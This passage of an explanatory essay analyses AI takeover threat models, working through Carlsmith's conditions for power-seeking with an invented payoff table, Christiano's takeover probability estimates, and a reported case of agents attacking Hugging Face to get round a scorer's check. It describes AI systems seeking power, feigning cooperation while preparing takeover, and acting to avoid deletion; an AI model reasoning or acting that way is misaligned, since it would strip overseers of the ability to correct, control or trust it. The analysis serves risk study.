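Even a system with some chance of winning might not try. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, sets out the conditions necessary for an attempt to make sense from the system's point of view. The system must be able to make and carry out plans, and know enough about the world to see a way to take over. It must also care about results far enough in the future. A system whose only goal is to deliver coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes a year.

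If these conditions hold, the system's choice depends on how much it would gain from success, how likely success is, how bad failure would be, how strongly it objects to the methods required, and how much it could get by cooperating. Suppose the system values success at 100 and failure at 0. Trying to take power is then worthwhile only if 100 times the chance of success, minus the strength of its objection to the methods on the same scale, is more than the value of cooperating. The figures below are invented.

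| The system | Value of cooperating | Cost it places on the methods | Tries only if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can get most of what it wants by cooperating | 90 | 0 | 90% |
| Wants far more than people will give it | 10 | 0 | 10% |
| Wants far more, but strongly objects to deception and violence | 10 | 50 | 60% |
| Expects its developers to delete it soon | 1 | 0 | 1% |

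Obstacles can therefore prevent attempts as well as defeat them. If the chance of success is 3 per cent, only the system that expects deletion will try. Developers can also change the values in the other columns by training systems to object to deception or by giving them more of what they want when they cooperate. These measures don't have to work perfectly. In the third row, an objection to the methods raises the threshold from 10 to 60 per cent.

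Unfortunately, an AI system may know its chances better than people do. In the example with a shared cause, a system that knew which case it was in would put its chance of success at 77 per cent in the first case and less than 1 per cent in the second. The system that wants far more than people will give it would then try only in the first case. Obstacles would deter the attempts that were going to fail anyway, and people would get no warning from failed attempts.

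This assumes that the system judges its situation well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and much of their work was an attempt to get round that check. Systems that misjudge their chances this badly are likely to make some early, unsuccessful attempts to take power.

An AI system could also cooperate while preparing to take over. A comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* predicts that systems with a reason to appear cooperative will choose plans that look harmless but improve their position. Such a system would cooperate partly to get a better chance of taking over later. Rewarding its cooperation would delay an attempt without making the system safe, and people would have to use the delay to find out its real goals.

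### Christiano's warning

Most arguments for AI-led takeover don't say when it would happen. Christiano estimated the timing in three lectures in Toronto in November 2026, speaking for himself and not for the OpenAI Foundation. He said there was a high risk of takeover within three years and some real risk within six to twelve months. He defined takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and a president would be as powerless to stop them as one person would be to stop the US military.

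He said he had no mathematical model behind his estimates and that any number would be a subjective opinion. He gave several numbers, which depend on different conditions. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports the ones he gave in September. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) is an interview recorded after the lectures, and the blog thezvi quotes the relevant passages.

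| When he said it | What might happen | His probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Catastrophic loss of control within one year | 4% | None reported |
| September | Catastrophic loss of control within three years | 15% | None reported |
| November | Superintelligence within one year | About one in three | Developers don't slow down |
| November | Loss of control within one year | Nearer 10% than 1% | None |
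| November | Loss of control within one year | Well above 10% | Developers go at full speed without precautions that slow them down |
| November | AI takeover, with no date given | About 50% | Developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can |

The November figures are roughly consistent. If there is a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, and an even chance of a takeover if it arrives, the result is about 17 per cent. Christiano didn't present it as a multiplication, but someone could disagree with either step, doubting that superintelligence is so close or that it would escape control and win.

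On the first point, Christiano relies on evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. Infobae reports that he cited a benchmark of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. AI systems acceptably completed fewer than 2 per cent of these jobs a year earlier and about 40 per cent by November. Over two months he raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from 50 per cent to about two thirds, though he had little confidence in the data. These results are weaker evidence about robots or weapons.

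Christiano and Steckler disagree on the second point. Steckler expects slow factories and weapons that need human crews to give people time. Christiano expects the system to have advantages in politics and persuasion as well as in hacking, robots and new weapons. An AI system that set people against one another would not have to fight most of them. There is some evidence that AI is persuasive, but none that it could persuade an army to let it take over a country.

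His account also requires a local loss of control to grow into a global one. He told Patel that an incident like the Hugging Face attack could be hard to recover from if a much more capable model caused it. thezvi says many people probably don't believe this, and lists several ways such an incident could end better. The system might stop once it had secured its reward, judge going further too risky, or give itself away before the damage was irreversible. But a system that wanted to protect its reward permanently would have a reason to keep going.

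Christiano wants developers to slow down now, until they have better security and ways of managing the risk. His interview with Patel gives a reason to put security first. If a company paused because its newest model seemed dangerous, and a rival state then stole the model, the company could no longer control how fast work continued.

Outsiders can't check some of the evidence that worries Christiano most. Three METR researchers spent weeks at Anthropic examining private data on how much AI was accelerating the company's research. According to Infobae, Christiano said they had reached a conclusion similar to his but could not publish the results.
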